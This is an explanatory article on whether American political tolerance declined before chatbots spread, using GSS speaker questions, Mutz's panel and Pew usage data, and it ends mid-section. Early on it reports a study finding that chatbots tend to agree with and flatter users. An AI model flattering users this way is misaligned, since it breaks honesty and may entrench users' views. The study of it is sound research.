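# Did tolerance for opposing views fall before large language models? What the surveys show

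## The claim and the dates that test it

Political tolerance is the willingness to let people speak, teach, publish and organise even when one dislikes their views. Researchers have measured it in the United States since the 1950s, mostly by asking people whether someone unpopular, such as a communist or a racist, should be allowed to give a speech or keep a job teaching in a college. Several surveys now suggest that tolerance has fallen, and chatbots such as ChatGPT are among the suspected causes. These chatbots run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text.

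The suspicion rests on chatbots' sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user. In *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (2024), Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues fed opinionated statements to five chatbots and labelled each reply as agreeing or disagreeing. All five tended to agree, some more strongly than others. Someone who talks to such a chatbot every day might lose patience with people who argue back. This effect on people is a guess, though. The study tested only chatbots, which are now several generations old.

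The best-known sharp decline in tolerance, the drop in Americans' willingness to let a racist give a public speech, came before ChatGPT existed. Some smaller declines came after it, and some measures never fell. Whether tolerance fell before chatbots could have affected it therefore depends largely on the measure and on exactly when the interviews took place.

### Putting up with what one dislikes

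According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Toleration*, a tolerant person objects to a belief or practice, has reasons to accept it anyway, and has a limit beyond which they would no longer accept it. For example, a voter tolerates communists if they think communism is wicked, believe everyone has a right to speak, and would still stop a speaker who was urging a crowd to burn down a building. Without the objection, the voter would be indifferent or approving rather than tolerant. The voter doesn't need the power to silence anyone, as long as they believe they wouldn't use it if they had it. This matters for surveys because hardly any respondents have the power to ban a speaker.

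Tolerance involves objecting to a view, and the objection is the part surveys most easily miss. The political scientist Diana Mutz (2024) writes in *Freedom of Speech in the Post-Floyd Era* that "one cannot 'tolerate' speech that one agrees with". The General Social Survey (GSS) of American adults has recorded large increases since the 1970s in support for the speech rights of atheists, communists and homosexuals. But over the same decades the country became less religious and the Cold War ended. Mutz argues that many people who would now let an atheist speak have nothing against atheists, in which case their answers are weak evidence of how they treat views they do dislike.

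Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus had raised the same objection in *An Alternative Conceptualization of Political Tolerance* in 1979. They let respondents pick a group they strongly opposed, then asked about that group's rights. Measured this way, American tolerance had changed little between the 1950s and the 1970s, though much other research reported a rise over that period.

Growing dislike of a group can look like falling tolerance in surveys, just as growing indifference can look like rising tolerance. Mutz notes that some of the earlier "tolerance" of racists may have come from people who did not think especially badly of them. When such people come to dislike racists and say so, the survey figure falls, even though they have not given up any principle.

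Liking the other side is also different from tolerating its views. Political scientists use the term affective polarization for the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Someone can detest the other party and still defend its right to hold a rally, or dislike it only mildly and still want a book by one of its members removed from the library. So evidence that Democrats and Republicans have grown colder towards each other does not by itself show that either would silence the other.

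People also hold beliefs about how tolerant others are, and press reports often present these as measures of tolerance. *Political Intolerance* (2026), a July poll by Rasmussen Reports, found that 71% of likely US voters thought Americans were less tolerant of each other's political opinions than in the past, while 11% thought they were more tolerant. The question was about Americans in general, so the answers don't show what respondents themselves would permit.

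There is good reason to distrust such beliefs as a guide to change. For *The illusion of moral decline* (2023), Mastroianni and Gilbert collected 177 survey questions that asked some 220,000 Americans between 1949 and 2019 whether other people's morals had got better or worse. On 84% of the questions a majority said worse, and the share saying so was about the same whatever the year. They also examined 107 questions that asked people to describe the behaviour of those around them at the time, such as whether others try to be helpful. About 4.5 million people answered these between 1965 and 2020, and their descriptions did not get worse. Mastroianni and Gilbert were studying kindness and honesty, so their result applies to political tolerance only by analogy, but it suggests that a large majority would report a decline in tolerance whether or not one had happened. The share of voters reporting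 a decline to Rasmussen was 77% in 2021, before ChatGPT, and lower in 2026.

### When Americans began to use chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on November 30, 2022 (HISTORY.com, *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released*, 2025). Large language models existed before then, including OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, but the release of ChatGPT sharply raised the number of people talking to one. ChatGPT passed 100 million monthly users within two months (Pew Research Center, *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT*, 2023).

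Pew, a nonpartisan research organisation, has since several times asked national samples of US adults about their use. The figures below come from that first report and from the question-by-question results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026).

| Dates of the interviews | What respondents reported | Share of US adults |
| --- | --- | --- |
| March 13–19, 2023 | Had used ChatGPT for fun, learning or work | 14% |
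| July 17–23, 2023 | Had ever used ChatGPT | 18% |
| February 7–March 11, 2024 | Had ever used ChatGPT | 23% |
| August 12–18, 2024 | Had ever used any AI chatbot | 33% |
| February 24–March 2, 2025 | Had ever used ChatGPT | 34% |
| February 17–23, 2026 | Use ChatGPT | 44% |
| February 17–23, 2026 | Use any AI chatbot | 49% |
| February 17–23, 2026 | Use a chatbot at least once a day | 24% |

Until 2025 Pew asked whether people had "ever used" these tools, which includes anyone who tried ChatGPT once and gave up. In 2026 Pew asked whether they "ever use" them, which excludes such people if they answer literally. The rise from 33% to 49% for chatbots of any kind therefore probably understates the increase in people who have tried one. Pew also used to ask only people who had heard at least a little about chatbots, and counted everyone else as non-users, but this probably made little difference.

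Use is very uneven. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) reported that 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, against 23% of those aged 65 and over. Most of this use has little to do with politics, and only 13% of adults get news from chatbots. On the other hand, 60% read the AI-written summaries that appear above search results, so more people read the output of language models than talk to one. (A summary of search results doesn't flatter its reader over a long conversation, so it fits the sycophancy story less well.)

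Chatbots could have had some effect on tolerance from December 2022 onwards, but a large national effect in the first year is hard to believe because too few people used them. Suppose that chatbots affect only their users. By March 2023, 14% of adults had tried ChatGPT. For a national measure of tolerance to have fallen five percentage points by then, more than a third of those users would have had to switch from a tolerant answer to an intolerant one within four months. By February 2026, when 49% were using chatbots, about one user in ten would have been enough.

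### What the dates can settle

A fall in tolerance that was complete before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022 cannot be due to chatbots. This is the only firm conclusion the dates allow. Mutz interviewed a national sample four times between February 2020 and October 2022, and in every round Democrats were less willing than Republicans to grant free expression to the groups they most disliked. ChatGPT cannot explain that difference, because the last interviews took place a month before its release.

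If a survey organisation asked a question before ChatGPT's release and didn't ask it again until some time after, the two results can't establish when any fall between them happened. For example, if 60% of respondents would let a certain speaker appear in spring 2021 and 54% would in spring 2024, all six points could have been lost in the year and a half before the release, or all six afterwards. Estimating a value for November 2022 from a straight line between the two figures doesn't help, because the line assumes that opinion moved at a steady rate. Only another reading close to the release would narrow down the timing.

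A fall that happened entirely after the release is compatible with an effect of chatbots but does not show one. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free-speech organisation, polls college students every year about whether six hypothetical speakers, three with conservative views and three with liberal ones, should be allowed to appear on campus. Briefly's *Tolerance for Controversial Campus Speakers Declines* reports that the share saying yes fell by at least five points for all six between 2024 and 2025. For a speaker claiming that transgender people have a mental illness, it fell from 32% to 25%. Students are heavy users of chatbots, but a presidential election also took place between the two polls and fits the timing equally well.

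Some measures of tolerance fell both before and after the release. If support for a speaker had been dropping by a point a year since 2015 and kept dropping at the same rate after 2022, the simplest explanation would be that whatever caused the earlier fall was still at work. A chatbot effect would be a more interesting hypothesis if the pace changed, especially if it changed most among the people who use chatbots most. Measures that never fell give no sign of harm from chatbots, though in principle two opposing influences could have cancelled out.

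The interview dates are the ones that count, because publication often comes much later. Mutz's article appeared in 2024 and describes opinion up to October 2022. Mastroianni and Gilbert published in June 2023, after ChatGPT's release, using survey answers that ended in 2020. FIRE reported its 2025 poll in the 2026 edition of its rankings. A reader who goes by the year on the cover can easily put a decline on the wrong side of the release.

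### Reading a survey trend

Most long-running trends in public opinion come from repeated cross-sections, surveys in which researchers ask a new sample of people the same question each time. These show how opinion has changed in the population as a whole, but not which people changed their minds. Finding that out requires a panel, in which researchers survey the same people repeatedly.

Mutz's study is a panel, so it can track changes in individuals that a cross-section would miss. Respondents chose the group they liked least from a list of nine left-leaning and nine right-leaning ones. The share choosing a group on the right was nearly the same in October 2020 (70%) and October 2022 (72%). Yet among the people who answered in all four rounds, 29% named a group on the left in some rounds and one on the right in others. Panels also lose respondents. Of the 2,891 people who answered Mutz's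 tolerance questions in the first round, 2,233 answered them in all four, and Mutz had to add new respondents along the way to keep the sample representative.

Either kind of survey questions a sample of some 260 million American adults, often just a few thousand people, and a different sample would have given slightly different answers, a chance variation called sampling error. Rasmussen's poll of July 2026 had 1,081 respondents and a margin of error of 3 points at the 95% level, meaning that about 95 out of 100 samples drawn in the same way would land within 3 points of the true figure. The margin for a change between two polls is larger, because both polls have sampling error. If the 2021 poll was about the same size, the two margins combine to $\sqrt{3^2 + 3^2} \approx 4.2$ points. The drop from 77% to 71% is 6 points, so it is probably real, though a 3-point drop could easily have been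 chance.

Margins of error also grow quickly when researchers look at only part of a sample, as they must to study young people or daily chatbot users. Pew's February 2026 survey had 5,119 respondents and a margin of 1.6 points, but the margin was 10 points for the 127 who had heard nothing at all about AI.

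## Whether unpopular speakers should be allowed to speak, 1954 to 2024

The longest American record of political tolerance begins in 1954, when fear of communism was near its height. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer sent interviewers to a national sample of adults to describe an unpopular person, such as an admitted communist, and ask whether that person should be allowed to make a speech in the community, teach in a college, or have a book in the public library. In these named-group questions, the researcher chooses the unpopular person, whereas in the method of Sullivan and colleagues the respondent does. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, adopted the questions when it began the General Social Survey in 1972 and has asked them of new samples ever since. Mutz calls them the only source on long-term change in support for free expression.

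### The targets and the settings

Davis, in *On the Seemingly Relentless Progress in Americans' Support for Free Expression 1972-2006*, explains how the list of speakers in the surveys grew. Stouffer asked about atheists, communists and socialists, and critics complained that liberals find all three easier to tolerate. NORC added a homosexual in 1973, dropped the socialist in the mid-1970s, and added two figures from the right, a racist and a militarist, in 1976. A Muslim clergyman who preaches hatred of the United States joined the list in 2008.

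The one-word labels are a little misleading. The "atheist" is someone "against all churches and religion", which is different from not believing in God. The "militarist" wants to abolish elections and let the military run the country. *Clergyman, Cleric, and Religious Leader* (Morgan 2019) lists the wording of all 18 items, one for each of six targets in each of three settings.

The racist-speaker question, the General Social Survey's *spkrac*, is typical. The respondent hears about "a person who believes that Black people are genetically inferior". The question itself starts "If such a person wanted to make a speech in your community" and, after naming the topic of the speech, ends "should he be allowed to speak, or not?" (In the 2018 wording that Morgan lists, the phrase is "Blacks" and not "Black people".)

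The tolerant answer is no on some items, such as those about whether to remove a book from the library or fire a communist teacher. This is useful because a respondent who tends to say yes to everything will look tolerant on some items and intolerant on others.

Levine noted in *there has been no decrease in toleration of differences* (2020) that the speech question doesn't specify who would allow or forbid the speech. The First Amendment stops the government from banning the racist's speech, but a school or a congregation can decline to host it. Levine, a professor of citizenship at Tufts University, opposes state censorship but would still object to a formal, sanctioned speech of this kind in a community such as a town council or a university. Someone with these views could honestly answer "not allowed". The question has always been ambiguous in this way, so the ambiguity affects the trend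 less than the level of tolerance measured in any one year, unless people have come to read the question differently.

### The long rise

In 1954, 38% of people who gave an answer would have let an atheist speak, and 28% would have let a communist speak. Only 12% would have let an atheist teach, and 6% a communist. By 1974, the figures had risen to 63% and 60% for speaking, and 43% and 44% for teaching. Davis knew of no study from the years in between that included these questions, so the largest recorded change in American tolerance can be dated only to somewhere in those twenty years.

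Davis analyzed 22 rounds of the survey from 1972 to 2006, averaging each target's three settings into one score and fitting a straight line through the results. Tolerance of the atheist, the communist and the militarist rose by about half a percentage point a year, and tolerance of the homosexual by three quarters of a point. Based on the fitted lines, tolerance of these four targets rose between 15 and 25 points over the whole period. Tolerance of the racist rose only 4 points, which Davis considered trivial even though it was statistically significant.

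Much of the rise came from the groups that were least tolerant at the start. These groups changed the most, and Americans' answers grew more alike. People without a college degree became more tolerant by about 0.4 points a year, averaged over all the targets, while college graduates did not change. Tolerance also grew faster in the South than elsewhere, and faster in smaller places than in the 13 largest metropolitan areas.

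National tolerance can rise because people change their minds, or because older people die and more tolerant younger ones take their place. Davis tried to separate the two. With schooling and year of birth held constant, tolerance fell slightly over time, by about 0.13 points a year. The national rise therefore came from replacement and longer schooling rather than from people generally becoming more tolerant. The effect of replacement was also weakening, because tolerance increased with year of birth up to about 1952 and then decreased. Each new generation after the early baby boomers was a little less tolerant than its schooling alone would predict.

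Davis concluded that the rise in tolerance might stop or even reverse, because the less tolerant groups had less catching up left to do, the growth in schooling seemed to have levelled off, and later generations were no longer more tolerant than earlier ones. The interviews he used ended in 2006, so his argument for a possible decline did not involve chatbots.

Davis also answered the complaint that these targets no longer frighten anyone. People who would silence one target tend to want to silence the others, even targets as different as a communist and a racist, and the 15 items behave statistically like measurements of a single trait. The answers should not go together this way if the questions only measured how much people dislike communists or atheists. Liking a target also didn't predict tolerating it very well. People who wanted interracial marriage to be illegal were less willing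 than others to let a racist speak, teach or have a book in the library.

This is good evidence that some people are more tolerant than others in general, and that the questions measure more than feelings about one group. But it is weaker evidence about the trend. If the whole country came to fear communists less when the Cold War ended, the answers of tolerant and intolerant people would have shifted in the same direction, and the correlations between the items could have stayed the same.

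The rise continued for a while after Davis's data ended. Smith, Son and Schapiro (2015), in *Trends in Public Attitudes about Civil Liberties, 1972-2014*, found public support for civil liberties at a record high in 2014. Across the 15 items that NORC had asked since 1976, the average tolerant share rose from 53.5% to 70.2%. The racist was again the exception, with an average gain of 2.5 points. Support for keeping his book in the library and letting him teach rose slightly, but support for letting him speak fell from 61.5% to 59.5%. Smith and colleagues thought that growing disapproval of racists had held back a larger increase.

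Morgan's figures for 2018, the last round before the pandemic, exclude people who answered "don't know":

| Target | Would allow a speech | Would allow college teaching | Would keep the library book |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Homosexual | 90.1% | 89.4% | 86.6% |
| Atheist | 82.2% | 70.3% | 81.1% |
| Militarist | 73.4% | 61.8% | 76.6% |
| Communist | 70.9% | 68.0% | 75.2% |
| Racist | 58.6% | 43.9% | 62.0% |
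| Muslim clergyman | 48.3% | 36.0% | 53.3% |

Morgan also estimated the yearly change between 2008 and 2018. Tolerance of the first four targets in the table rose by 0.4 to 0.8 points a year in every setting. Tolerance of the clergyman also rose, but by too little to rule out chance. For the racist, support for allowing a speech hardly changed, while support for allowing his teaching and his book each fell by about 0.4 points a year, or some 4 points over the decade. These modest declines are the earliest in the modern part of the series, and they came before the pandemic and years before ChatGPT.

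### The fall after 2018

The table below shows tolerant answers as a share of all yes and no answers to four General Social Survey questions in their original wording. The shares are unweighted and calculated from the counts NORC publishes for each round. The questions are about a racist speaker (*spkrac*), a communist speaker (*spkcom*), a clergyman (*spkmslm*) and an atheist teaching in college (*colath*).

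| Year | Racist may speak | Communist may speak | Muslim clergyman may speak | Atheist may teach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1972 | | 53.7% | | 41.9% |
| 1976 | 62.0% | 55.8% | | 42.2% |
| 1985 | 56.8% | 58.6% | | 46.8% |
| 1994 | 62.6% | 68.3% | | 54.3% |
| 2006 | 62.6% | 68.2% | | 62.5% |
| 2008 | 59.8% | 66.4% | 42.7% | 62.5% |
| 2012 | 60.0% | 68.6% | 44.4% | 64.6% |
| 2016 | 61.0% | 71.3% | 44.5% | 66.8% |
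| 2018 | 57.9% | 70.0% | 46.2% | 66.9% |
| 2021 | 48.8% | 73.4% | 48.1% | 69.6% |
| 2022 | 51.2% | 70.1% | 47.3% | 66.9% |
| 2024 | 49.1% | 66.0% | 43.2% | 63.3% |

NORC asked about the racist speaker in 25 rounds from 1976 to 2018, and the share who would let him speak was always between 56.8% and 64.2%. In 2021 it was 48.8%, eight points below the lowest earlier reading. Tolerance of the other three rose slightly over the same interval.

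The figures in this table are unweighted, which makes them a bit low. The survey samples one adult from each household, so a person who lives alone is more likely to be chosen than someone in a household of four adults. Weights correct for this and for groups who respond less often. Morgan's weighted figures for 2018 are higher than the unweighted ones by about 1 point for the racist and the communist, 2 for the clergyman, and 3 for the atheist teacher. If the gap stays about the same size, it shouldn't much affect changes from one round to the next. The weighted figures for the atheist's speech rise steadily, from 66.1% in 1972 to 79.3% in 2014, including "don't knows", and then to 82.2% in 2018, excluding them.

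Could the fall in tolerance of the racist be sampling error? The standard error of a percentage is roughly the typical distance between a sample's result and the true figure. For a share $p$ among $n$ people it is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the difference between two independent samples, the squared standard errors add up. In 2018, 1,539 people answered yes or no to the racist-speaker question, and in 2021 1,310 did, so the standard error of the change is

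$$\sqrt{\frac{0.579 \times 0.421}{1539} + \frac{0.488 \times 0.512}{1310}} \approx 0.019,$$

or 1.9 points. The fall was 9.1 points, nearly five standard errors. By the usual convention, researchers call a change significant if it is at least about two standard errors, because chance alone produces a change that large only about one time in twenty.

This formula understates the standard error because it assumes that NORC picks each person independently from the whole country. NORC's interviewers work in a limited number of areas, and neighbours tend to resemble each other, so each extra interview adds less information. Davis's rule is to multiply the variance by 1.5, which increases the standard error by about 22% and still leaves the fall at four standard errors. That increase may be too small, since Morgan's standard error for the racist speaker in 2018 is 1.7 points, against about 1.3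 from the simple formula. Applying Morgan's ratio to both years still leaves the fall at more than three and a half standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

That calculation covers only sampling error. NORC moved most of the survey online in 2021 because of the pandemic, and it cautions in the General Social Survey's *What's New in 2024* that changes since then may partly reflect the new methods.

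NORC conducted the 2021 round between December 2020 and May 2021, so the whole decline in tolerance happened at least eighteen months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022. The 2022 interviews ran from May to December, and only about the last three weeks came after the release, when very few people had tried the chatbot. The 2022 round is therefore a nearly ideal last measurement from before chatbots.

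The share of respondents who would allow a racist to speak has barely moved since 2021. It rose by 2.4 points in 2022 and fell by 2.1 in 2024, and each change is about one standard error. Its decline happened before chatbots arrived, and it did not fall noticeably further as they spread.

### From 2022 to 2024

The 2024 survey repeated the 2022 design, mixing face-to-face, online and telephone interviews, so the two rounds are safer to compare with each other than with 2018. This is also the first comparison in the series that could reflect an effect of chatbots. NORC was still interviewing in July 2024, when Joe Biden withdrew from the presidential race.

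The table below shows the changes over these two years, with the 2018 to 2021 fall for comparison. The second communist row uses a newer wording (*spkcomy* in the General Social Survey), which NORC has put to a separate random part of the sample since 2021. It refers to "a self-identified Communist" and drops the "he". The last column applies Davis's allowance for clustering.

| Question | Change in points | Standard error | Change in standard errors | The same, with Davis's allowance |
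| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racist speaker, 2018 to 2021 | −9.1 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Racist speaker, 2022 to 2024 | −2.1 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Communist speaker, 2022 to 2024 | −4.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| Communist speaker, newer wording, 2022 to 2024 | −1.4 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Muslim clergyman speaking, 2022 to 2024 | −4.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Atheist teaching, 2022 to 2024 | −3.6 | 1.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

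Tolerance of the communist and tolerance of the clergyman each fell by about 4 points. Both changes are borderline significant with the simple formula and not significant with Davis's allowance. Davis took a result seriously only at three standard errors or more, and none of the changes after 2022 is close to that.

Several small falls together are stronger evidence of a real fall than one alone, but less so than it seems, because largely the same people answered the questions about the racist, the communist and the clergyman. If the 2024 sample happened to include a few too many people who are intolerant in general, all three figures would be low together. This is a real possibility because Davis found that answers to the items are correlated.

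The newer communist wording is more informative because a separate group of people answered it. Support in that group fell from 67.9% to 66.5%, a change that chance could easily produce. NORC assigned the two wordings at random, so the two groups can be combined. The combined fall is 2.7 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is slightly less than two standard errors even before allowing for clustering.

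The atheist question gives the best evidence of a real decline. NORC asked both groups this question, so it has about twice as many answers. The 3.6-point fall is still just above two standard errors after Davis's allowance. A small drop in tolerance between 2022 and 2024 is more likely than not, but the survey can't establish its size.

Some of this decline may have started earlier. Between 2021 and 2022, tolerance of the communist speaker fell by 3.3 points and tolerance of the atheist teacher by 2.7, almost entirely before ChatGPT existed. These changes are also of borderline significance, and the 2021 figures might have been unusually high because of the switch to online interviews. If these changes are real, though, both measures fell at least as fast before ChatGPT's release as after it.

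For chatbots to have caused the later 4-point fall, between one in eight and one in six users would have had to switch to an intolerant answer, based on Pew's 2024 figures. That isn't impossible, but it would be a large and quick effect for tools that many of those people had only tried a few times.

### Left and right

Levine's 2020 post responded to an open letter in *Harper's Magazine*, whose signatories warned that norms of open debate were weakening. Levine reasoned that if they were right, Americans should have become less willing to tolerate a racist speech, but found no significant change in the General Social Survey up to 2018. The 2018 figure was low but within the margin of error of the long-run average. People at the left end of the survey's seven-point liberal-to-conservative scale had, if anything, been more tolerant. On average over the years, 67.6% of them would tolerate such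 a speech, against 61.3% of the whole sample, and their trend was also flat.

The next two rounds overtook this conclusion. In a later post, which adds the 2021 and 2022 data, Levine reports a very noticeable decline in tolerance of both racist and militarist speakers since 2020. Different people were behind each fall:

- For the racist speaker, Levine attributes the decline entirely to people who place themselves on the left.
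- For the militarist, support dropped by similar amounts on the left and the right.
- For the anti-religious speaker there was a modest decline, which seems to come from a drop of five points on the right.

The last of these is specific to speech. The share of respondents who would allow the atheist to teach in a college was 66.9% in both 2018 and 2022.

If a third of respondents place themselves on the left and nobody else changed, then for Levine's first claim to hold, the left's support for letting the racist speak must have fallen by about 27 points between 2018 and 2021 to lower the national figure by 9. That is a very large shift for three years on a question where support had been stable for four decades. Part of the drop could have occurred without anyone changing their view of racist speech, if some of the more tolerant liberals began to call themselves moderates.

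Levine presumes that antiracist movements explain the fall on the left and that the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021 explains the fall in support for advocates of military rule. The Capitol explanation fits the dates quite well, since NORC was in the middle of its 2021 interviews when the attack happened. The antiracism explanation fits less neatly with Mutz's panel, which already showed a gap between Democrats and Republicans three months before the murder of George Floyd set off the protests of 2020. However, Mutz was not asking about racists in particular.

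## Which speech lost support, and among whom

In the 1970s, young people, college graduates and liberals were the Americans most willing to tolerate unpopular speakers, whether racist or communist. By 2018, these groups were no longer the most tolerant of racist speakers. Chong, Citrin and Levy (2022) argue in *The Realignment of Political Tolerance in the United States* that Americans now treat speech that demeans people by race, gender or religion as a separate category. Tolerance of this speech has fallen, while tolerance of other unpopular speech has kept rising.

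They attribute this to a change in what people learn about free speech. Since the 1980s, legal scholars and universities have increasingly argued that slurs and similar speech don't deserve legal protection because they injure their targets and hold back equality. (The Supreme Court has never accepted a hate-speech exception to the First Amendment.) In their account, people pick up such norms from professors, journalists, political leaders and one another. They expect the most change among people who hear the argument most often and whose values incline them to accept it. Young people grew up with it, graduates met it at university and often again at work, and liberals already cared a great deal about equality.

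The evidence all predates ChatGPT and comes mostly from the General Social Survey up to 2018. Chong and colleagues add a national survey experiment from February 2021 and two experiments on Californian voters, from August 2016 and January 2020.

### Who was tolerant in 1976 and in 2018

Chong and colleagues averaged each respondent's answers on speaking, teaching and the library book into a score from 0 (never tolerant) to 1 (always tolerant). If a group averages 0.67 for the racist, its members gave the tolerant answer about two times out of three. The "leftists" category combines the atheist and the communist.

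| Group | Racist, 1976 | Racist, 2018 | Militarist, 1976 | Militarist, 2018 | Leftists, 1976 | Leftists, 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 40 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 40 and over | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| Liberal | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Moderate | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Conservative | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
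| No college degree | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| College degree | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Everyone | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The national score for the racist hardly moved because people under 40 became much less tolerant of him while people over 40 became more tolerant, and these two large changes nearly cancelled out. Many people over 40 in 2018 had been under 40 in 1976, so this is roughly the pattern we would expect if people kept the views of their youth.

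Graduates' score for the racist fell the most, from 0.84 to 0.61. Some of this drop could be because graduates were a more select group in 1976, when fewer people went to college. But that should also have lowered their score for communists and atheists, which stayed at 0.86. Liberals' score for the racist fell by 0.12 while conservatives' did not change, which left no significant difference between the two groups.

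Mutz objects that young people's lead in tolerance over older people shrank for every target. It fell by more than 70% for militarists and leftists too, so the racist may be less of a special case than he seems. But the gaps narrowed in different ways. The younger group became less tolerant of the racist, whereas both groups became more tolerant of the militarist and the leftists, and the older group caught up.

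Chong and colleagues estimated the effects of birth year and survey year together to see whether tolerance had changed because people changed their minds or because new generations replaced old ones. This assumes that ageing itself has no effect, which can't be fully checked with these data. With the mix of generations held constant, tolerance of all three kinds of speaker changed little from survey to survey, so nearly all of the change in tolerance came from differences between generations. Each generation before the baby boomers was more tolerant of all three than the one before it. Tolerance of militarists and leftists kept rising in later generations, but tolerance of racists slipped among the boomers and dropped sharply from Generation X (born from 1964) onwards.

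Graduates born before the baby boom scored about 0.20 higher on tolerance of racist speech than non-graduates, but Millennial and younger graduates score no higher than non-graduates their own age. Tolerance of racist speech has declined markedly only among white Americans, and the decline is about equal for men and women. Black Americans used to be less tolerant of racist speech than whites, but this difference has disappeared in the youngest generations.

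This account fits the slow changes up to 2018 much better than the nine-point drop in 2021. Only about one in twenty American adults in 2021 had turned 18 since 2018. Even if these new adults were 30 points less tolerant than the people they replaced, the national figure would have fallen by only 1.5 points. Most of the drop must therefore have come from adults who would have answered differently in 2018, or from the survey's move online.

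### The harm-and-equality explanation

Chong and colleagues searched the *New York Times* from 1950 to 2020 for articles about free speech. The number of articles showed no trend, but the share that also mentioned hate speech, equality or related terms jumped in the early 1990s, subsided, and rose much more steeply in the 2010s. The first jump came at about the time that a gap opened between tolerance of racists and tolerance of other speakers, around 1990. This is weak evidence of a link, because many other things changed in those years and we can't tell from one newspaper what most Americans heard.

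A better test is whether tolerance changed among people who care about racial equality. The General Social Survey asks why Black Americans are worse off on average, and offers explanations such as discrimination and lack of effort. After controlling for party, ideology, age, schooling, gender and race, Chong and colleagues found that people who blamed discrimination and poor access to education were more willing than others to let a racist speak in the older generations, but less willing in the younger ones. General liberalism, which they measured with 12 questions on religion, sex, public spending and the military, was associated with more tolerance of racists in every generation. The change is therefore specific to beliefs about racial equality, as the explanation predicts.

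The experiment of 2021 tested whether people object to demeaning speech or just to speech from the other side. Chong and colleagues randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the same questions. One question asked whether a humour magazine should keep the right to print what it wants. In one version the magazine ridiculed Black people, women or other minorities, in another it ridiculed people who warn about climate change, and in another it ridiculed military veterans. On the same 0 to 1 scale, the average scores were:

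| Respondents | Speech against minorities | Other right-wing speech | Left-wing speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liberals | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Moderates | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| Conservatives | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

In 2021, liberals tolerated right-wing speech as much as left-wing speech unless it targeted minorities. Conservatives tolerated right-wing speech whether or not it targeted minorities, and were much less tolerant of left-wing speech.

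Some questions came from surveys of the late 1970s, which allows a rough comparison over time. The share who would let the magazine ridicule minorities fell from 56% to 37%, while the share who would let a newspaper sell space to a group advocating war rose from 26% to 39%. The samples differ considerably, so the direction of these changes is more reliable than their size.

In the Californian experiments, voters read that a public university had invited a controversial speaker and that students wanted the event stopped. Liberals were less willing than conservatives to let the event go ahead for nine of the ten speakers, including some whose remarks offended people on the right, and the two groups tied on the tenth. For example, 49% of liberals and 80% of conservatives would have allowed a speaker who had said that stay-at-home mothers contribute nothing to society. A rule against demeaning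 people can explain this result more easily than hostility to the other party can. The rule also seems to cover more than insults, since only 56% of all respondents would have allowed a speaker who said that women who accuse men of sexual harassment should not automatically be believed.

The Californian surveys asked each question only once, so they can't show a change. Chong and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't test the effect of the arguments or observe the norm spreading from one person to another. The pattern fits their explanation, but people may also have come to see racist speech as more dangerous for reasons unrelated to universities. Many conservatives also believe that speech can be harmful. A survey of 1,415 adults by IGC (2025), an institute at Florida State University, found that most Americans think speech can be as damaging as physical violence, including 63% of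 conservative women and 44% of conservative men.

### Letting respondents name the target

In all of these surveys, the researchers chose the unpopular speaker, so Sullivan and colleagues' objection applies. When fear of communists fades, the General Social Survey records growing tolerance, even if nobody has become more willing to put up with views they dislike.

The least-liked-group method makes sure that every respondent has something to object to. It works as follows:

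1. The interviewer shows a list of controversial groups from the left and the right and asks which one the respondent likes least. In some versions, as Stevens (2018) notes in *The Skeptics are Wrong Part 3*, people can name a group that isn't on the list.
2. The interviewer asks whether that group should have particular rights, such as making a speech or teaching in a college.
3. The researcher averages the answers into one score, which is comparable between people who chose different groups.

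When surveys ask people about the group they like least, a conservative who picks communists and a liberal who picks the Ku Klux Klan face equally hard questions. Stevens reports that large majorities typically refuse rights to the group they pick. In *Political Tolerance and American Democracy* (1982), Sullivan, Piereson and Marcus concluded that Americans were probably as intolerant as ever and that "it is the targets of intolerance that have changed". But nobody had used this method in the 1950s, so any comparison with that decade has to assume which groups people would have picked.

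The method also has weaknesses. It asks people only about the group they dislike most, so someone who would let every group but one speak can look as intolerant as someone who would silence dozens. The results can also depend on which groups are listed. Mutz points out that one early study included the Black Panthers and the Symbionese Liberation Army, both of which had recently been involved in violence, so a respondent could refuse them a platform without being intolerant of their opinions. Gibson (1986), in *Pluralistic Intolerance in America*, found that people who would repress left-wing groups would also repress right-wing ones. If intolerance is that general, it may matter less which group the questions are about.

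### Mutz's panel, 2020 to 2022

Mutz used this method in a four-round NORC panel with 2,601 to 4,124 respondents per round. Respondents picked one group from the list of 18 and answered six questions about it. Four of the questions followed the General Social Survey. The other two asked whether the government should be allowed to monitor the group's email and social media accounts, and whether the government should make social media companies censor the group's posts.

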